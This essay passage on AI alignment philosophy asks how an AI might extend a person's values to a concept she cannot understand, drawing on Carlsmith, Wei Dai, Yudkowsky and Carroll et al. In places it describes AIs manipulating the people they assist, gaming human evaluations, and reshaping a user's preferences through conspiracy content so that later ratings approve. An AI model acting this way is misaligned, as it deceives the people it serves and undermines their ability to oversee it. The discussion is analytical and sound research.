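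The suggestion that people postpone the hardest questions is more convincing. They could first build AIs safe enough for ordinary research, then use them to work out how to extend the more delicate concepts. Carlsmith points out that people can't postpone questions about manipulation, since even those early AIs might be able to manipulate the people they were helping.

Wei Dai, commenting on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thought the essay underestimated the difficulty. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and there is no trustworthy standard for checking philosophical answers. AIs might therefore overtake people in most fields while lagging behind in philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop. Dai also doubted that human evaluations would remain reliable if a superhuman AI were optimising for them. Dai thought that using AIs to help people supervise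 other AIs had been underwhelming so far and faced special difficulties with philosophy. An AI could also seem philosophically competent while missing important parts of how people reason.

Dai's last criticism is that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much. Designers then have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise. Carlsmith acknowledged that people might extend their values differently even after reflection, and compared the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow with the question of whose values it should serve. That answer works reasonably well for Nadia, because the AI can follow her way of reasoning. But it will then copy her errors too, unless someone decides which of her habits are errors.

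Dai has suggested elsewhere that problems like these call for a breakthrough, an account of the right way to reflect that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Nobody has such an account. Dai later added a narrow way out, that AIs might recognise they are bad at philosophy and see why this is a reason to pause.

### Where the rule comes from

Nadia's verdicts fit all 256 extensions, so something else has to select one. De Blanc does this by assuming that similar behaviour means similar value. Armstrong's AI relies on its list of candidates, and Carlsmith's relies on habits it learned from human examples. Carlsmith's previous essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that AIs first train on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like concepts. This should help with manipulation. But no human has written a judgement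 of Q, so the AI's conclusions about Q in itself will depend on how its training happens to generalise.

A designer could write the rule down instead. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that an AI keep many value systems in play and, as new moral evidence arrives, change their probabilities as little as the evidence allows. The AI would do this within a constitution that protects people's welfare and the institutions they need to keep developing their ethics. Suppose the AI gives each of the three simple rules for Q a probability of 1/3, and new evidence raises the probability that Q is good to 1/2. The smallest change, measured by the same kind of divergence de Blanc used, leaves the other two rules at 1/4 each. This is a sensible way to learn, and people could inspect it. But Nadia cannot provide evidence about Q, so without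 another source of evidence the probabilities stay where the designer set them.

Researchers could test a rule of extension on concepts that are difficult but learnable. The AI would first predict Nadia's verdicts on situations involving a concept she hadn't met. A teacher would then explain the concept to her, and the researchers would compare her verdicts with the predictions. They would need a concept that people hadn't already written about, or the AI might repeat what others thought. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the rule works for other learnable concepts, but weaker evidence that it works for Q, which nobody could teach her.

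*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes two ways to get beyond what people can check directly. In one, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade more capable ones, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In the other, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build AIs that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust those AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked.

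Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but accepts that excellent reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. This is a serious limitation for Q, because AIs that reasoned and forecast equally well could still start from different rules for Q.

The AI can therefore extend Nadia's judgement as far as her own habits of reasoning go, which covers a good deal, including Q's effects and the importance of agony and deceit. Beyond that, its verdicts depend on its training, as the smarter Nadia's would depend on her tastes, and Nadia can check neither. Leaving her unenhanced makes it easier to separate what comes from her reasoning from what comes from the AI's training. A designer could require the AI to report which parts of a verdict would change if it had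 started with a different rule for Q, and Nadia could understand that report without understanding Q.

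## The view that some questions have no answer

Nadia has no children and has never thought about what she would name one. She surely wouldn't name a daughter after a disease, but there may be no fact about which name she would choose. She might pick one in March and another in June, depending on whom she met in between. If she has a daughter one day, she will be making the choice for the first time.

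On this view, Q is like the name. Nadia has no verdict on Q in itself until somebody makes one, so neither a smarter Nadia nor a very capable AI could discover one.

### Knowing everything about Bob

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke thought it "obviously indeterminate" how a person with a much larger brain would answer sums with enormous numbers. His reason was that nobody knows what would happen, but there could be a fact about it that nobody knows. A better way to argue for indeterminacy is to suppose that we know exactly what every possible version of a person would say, and then ask whether that would be enough to settle the question.

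*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an imaginary AI that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. After three showings his ratings total +100, although he wanted none of them before the first. The AI has complete information about Bob's preferences before and after the change, but it can't infer from them which set to follow.

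Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the change look desirable. Suppose the AI offers Bob swimming lessons, which he dreads before the first one and loves afterwards. Many people would now side with the later Bob, so their judgement can't depend on the preferences alone.

One could fairly reply that the two stories differ in other facts, since conspiracy theories are mostly false and swimming is good for the heart. This suggests that the ratings left something out. But we count those facts as relevant because we already care about truth and health. If a change in Nadia's attitude to Q depended on facts about Q that she couldn't understand, she would have no view on which of them mattered.

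Someone also has to choose how to extrapolate Nadia. If the designer chooses, the result depends partly on the designer. The choice could instead follow her present wishes, but these may conflict, since she might trust cool reasoning on some days and strong feeling on others. Asking an improved Nadia is circular, because someone must first have chosen how to improve her.

None of this shows that every question about Nadia's values is open. Hardly any reasonable way of extrapolating her values would lead her to want agony for its own sake. If nearly all of them led to the same verdict on Q, it would be pedantic to insist that she had no view on it. Someone who believes in moral facts can also say that Q is good or bad whatever Nadia would think. The argument is strongest when applied to Q's value in itself, and only if different ways of extrapolating her values lead to different verdicts,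 which nobody has been able to test.

### Deciding instead of finding out

Yudkowsky accepts part of this view. He thinks that some possible futures depend on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, and that an AI should leave those options open and wait. He doubts there is one grand theory of what people should care about. If there isn't, he says, people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

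The philosopher George Wilson made a similar proposal about language in *The Sceptical Solution* (2003), where he suggested that what we mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Kripke's sceptic had refuted only one view of meaning, in which speakers first pick out a property that then fixes every correct use of a word.

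In 2005, for example, astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an object about the size of Pluto. The way people had used the word "planet" left it unclear whether Eris was one. The next year astronomers voted for a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. It would be odd to say that they had discovered what "planet" had meant all along, but they did have reasons for their choice, such as not wanting to add a planet every time someone found another large icy object.

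Wilson's critics object that his account may collapse into subjectivism, so that whatever people end up saying is correct. Alexander Miller argues that it is also defeated by the challenge it was meant to avoid. Later uses of a word are finite too, so a sceptic could again propose a rule that fits all of them but diverges afterwards. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but it matters less to an AI's designer, who only needs a decision about the case at hand.

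The case of Q is different because the astronomers understood what Eris was. If Nadia can't understand Q, she can't find out whether she already values it in itself, and she can't decide whether to value it that way either, because deciding seems to require just as much understanding.

Nadia can still decide what an AI should do about Q, for example to leave it alone for now or to follow a particular mind's advice. On this view, smarter versions of her are possible advisers, and she isn't bound by what they say, even if they all agree. This seems right about her freedom to refuse, but it doesn't give her much help in choosing between advisers.

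The view also makes it more important that the AI doesn't decide for Nadia by accident. If she already had a hidden verdict, an AI that acted too early might get it wrong, and someone might later show the mistake. If she has none, an AI that fills the world with Q, and so leads people to grow up loving it, will have produced the attitudes that later seem to justify what it did.

### Why "don't" should carry further than "do"

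Yudkowsky names two ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear result. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Both reduce how much the AI should act on the result, as does *distance*, his measure of how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now.

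Yudkowsky proposes that "do this" should lose force much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He doesn't think this justifies encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

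An obvious objection is that if critics of enhancement are right and the distant Nadia is a different person, there seems to be no reason to count her veto.

Part of the answer is that obeying a mistaken veto usually does little harm. Suppose the AI can bring about any of 1,000 futures, one of which is best for Nadia as she is now, and a stranger with unrelated tastes picks one at random. If the AI obeys the stranger, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the best future when told "not that one", but a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing it when told "that one". A stranger's warning may also be evidence, as when we stop because someone shouts that the bridge is out.

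But the shout is useful because we already don't want to fall into a river. If the distant Nadia warns that Q makes people ill, the AI can check whether it does, and the present Nadia will care. If she warns only that Q is dreadful in itself, she may be reporting only her own taste, and the only reason to listen is that doing so has little downside.

A ban on Q can sacrifice a lot. If half of the 1,000 futures contain Q, the ban removes 500 of them and has an even chance of removing the best one. If 1,000 people as distant as Nadia each vetoed a different future, none would be left. Yudkowsky's rule partly accounts for this, since the AI needs more agreement to rule out a wide range of futures than a narrow one. The rule also prevents people from disguising a command as a veto. "Don't bring about any future except this one" rules out 999 futures, so it needs about as much support as a command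 would.

The rule works well when distant selves disagree about something that already exists in small amounts. If one distant Nadia loves Q and another hates it, an AI can obey the first by not destroying existing Q and the second by not making more. The rule fails if Q spreads by itself, because the second Nadia would then object to leaving it alone.

### Acting only on what every extension agrees on

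Instead of using advisers, a designer could have the AI act on a verdict about Q only if every extension of Nadia's judgement agrees on it. Machine-learning researchers have long used similar rules. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) calls its version the unanimity principle and connects it to work from 1977.

With all 256 extensions allowed, each situation with Q is good under half of them and bad under the other half, so the extensions never all agree and the AI never acts. The same thing can happen in machine learning. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) notes that an earlier method based on agreement can fail to select any cases.

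To get any verdicts, the designer has to rule out some extensions. Suppose Nadia holds that suffering is bad whatever Q is. This could mean that relieving pain never turns a good situation into a bad one. There are four pairs of situations with Q that differ only in whether anyone is in pain. Within each pair, both situations can be good, both can be bad, or only the painless one can be good. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 extensions. But on one of them everything with Q is good, and on another everything with Q is bad, so no situation with Q gets the same verdict on all 81.

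Or it could mean that any situation with Q in which someone is in pain is bad. This fixes the verdict on four of the eight situations. The other four could each be good or bad, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 extensions.

| What the designer assumes | Extensions left | New situations settled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 0 of 8 |
| Relieving pain never makes a good situation bad | 81 | 0 of 8 |
| Any situation with both pain and Q is bad | 16 | 4 of 8 |
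| Q makes no difference, counts as a good feature, or counts against a situation | 3 | 2 of 8 |

The third assumption settles four situations, the most of any, but the verdict in each is "bad". The AI would know what to avoid, but it would not be allowed to bring about any situation with Q. The assumption is also stricter than Nadia. She approves of a painful visit to the dentist because the patient agreed to it and knows what is going on, but the AI would condemn the same visit if Q were present. All 16 extensions give this verdict, and they may all be wrong about how Nadia would judge the visit.

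*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) makes the same distinction between agreement and correctness. Its method assumes a limit on how quickly a classifier's scores can change as photographs become less alike. It labels a photograph only if every classifier that meets this limit and fits the known labels would give it the same label. In a test with 10,000 photographs, 50 of them already labelled, the method could label about 80% of the photographs when the 50 were chosen one way, but only about 14% when they were chosen another way.

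This is impressive for so few labels, but the result depends on how the system measures likeness. Khosravani notes that if the representation changes, the guarantees have to be worked out again. The AI was supposed to find out how much difference Q makes, but its measure of likeness already assumes an answer. If the measure ignored Q, each situation with Q would be identical to one Nadia had already judged, and her verdicts would settle all eight, whereas they would settle none if it treated Q as an enormous difference.

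Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to people who change. They require that every version of a person the AI could produce prefers its plan to doing nothing, or at least doesn't mind it:

EU*θ*(plan) ≥ EU*θ*(doing nothing), for every *θ*

Here *θ* stands for a version of the person, and EU*θ* is how good that version expects the result to be. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. For Bob and the conspiracy theories, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims for an AI, including this one, and concluded that each either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

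They also admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define. If an AI already runs a hospital's ventilators, doing nothing could mean keeping them running or giving up control of them. If Q were about to appear anyway, an AI that did not intervene would be permitting it.

### Stopping and asking

Yudkowsky says that when spread and muddle make an extrapolation too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

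A programmer can't understand Q either, so calling one won't produce a verdict on it. But the programmer can decide whether the AI should carry on with everything else, and can make sure other people hear about the problem.

This safeguard works only if the AI detects when it should stop, which current systems do unreliably. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. In one case, a traveller who is going to Paris on 20 April asks for a flight that leaves from Paris that day. The agent should point out the contradiction instead of booking a flight. If a high-stakes action lacks enough justification, the agent should describe the risk and ask for explicit confirmation.

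*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which robotic agents acted despite being uncertain about what they saw or could physically do. It also warns that a model may register uncertainty that the part of the system choosing actions fails to use. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings were better at declining when the evidence they needed was plainly missing. An AI that understood Q would have plenty of evidence about Q but would lack Nadia's verdict, and it might not notice this if it had learned to supply its own verdicts.

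An AI that asked about everything would be useless. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) sensibly points out that a level of uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action can be unacceptable before an irreversible one. A designer could also block whole classes of irreversible actions in advance, so that less depends on the AI recognising each dangerous case. The AI could then study a small sample of Q but could not add Q to the atmosphere.

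### What caution costs

There may be great goods that nobody can yet understand. Bostrom thinks there is at least a serious possibility that something very precious lies outside the range of human experience, and he considers this a reason to find out. An AI that never acted on anything beyond Nadia's understanding would keep her from such goods for ever.

Someone who thinks Q has no value until people decide could answer that Nadia isn't missing anything, but that view might be wrong. One could even argue that an AI should always act as if there were an answer, since nothing is at stake if there is none. But people who already have firm values have plenty at stake even then. If the AI replaced Nadia's town with something that only her most distant self could enjoy, she would have lost the town.

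The cost of caution also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose people will live for 1,000 years with whatever the AI does, and will decide after 50 years whether they want Q, with an even chance of either decision. Count each year with Q as +1 if they turn out to want it and −1 if they don't. The expected totals are:

- Introduce Q now, permanently: 0
- Ban Q permanently: 0
- Wait 50 years and follow the decision: ½ × 950 = 475
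- Introduce Q now and remove it if they decide against it: ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 50 = 475

Waiting does no better than a trial that people can undo. Both do far better than either permanent choice, so on these numbers keeping the decision open matters more than doing nothing. In practice, a trial might change the people meant to judge it, which is a reason to keep it small.

Bostrom's proposal resembles a small trial. He wants real people to explore new capacities gradually, and thinks they can also learn from one another's experiences and from works of imagination. This avoids one objection to consulting a smarter model of Nadia, because the people who change also live with the results. It also fits the idea that people create some of their values, since the explorers would be deciding for themselves.

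He says exploration must not risk human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and ideally everyone should have the opportunity to take part. But he doesn't want people to wait longer than necessary. When he wrote in 2003, about 150,000 people were dying every day without access to the technologies he hoped for. Many of these deaths come from disease and ageing, though, which Nadia understands. An AI could work on those without a verdict on Q.

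Exploration works best for goods that people can take up separately. If some volunteers acquire a faculty for Q and enjoy Q at home, their neighbours can watch the results and decide for themselves. If Q would change the air that everyone breathes, the volunteers couldn't try it without imposing it on people who had refused.

Caution can also be hard to undo. Within two days of first writing his paper, Yudkowsky came to doubt that his rules about agreement and influence belonged in an AI's starting design, because he worried they would make it too difficult for people to agree on a large improvement to the programmers' original design. He now treated them as rules that people might later choose to adopt, and would keep them in the starting design only if they didn't get in the way of such changes. His worry seems right about rules that people could never relax. But an AI that began without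 any such rule might act on Q before anyone could ask for one.
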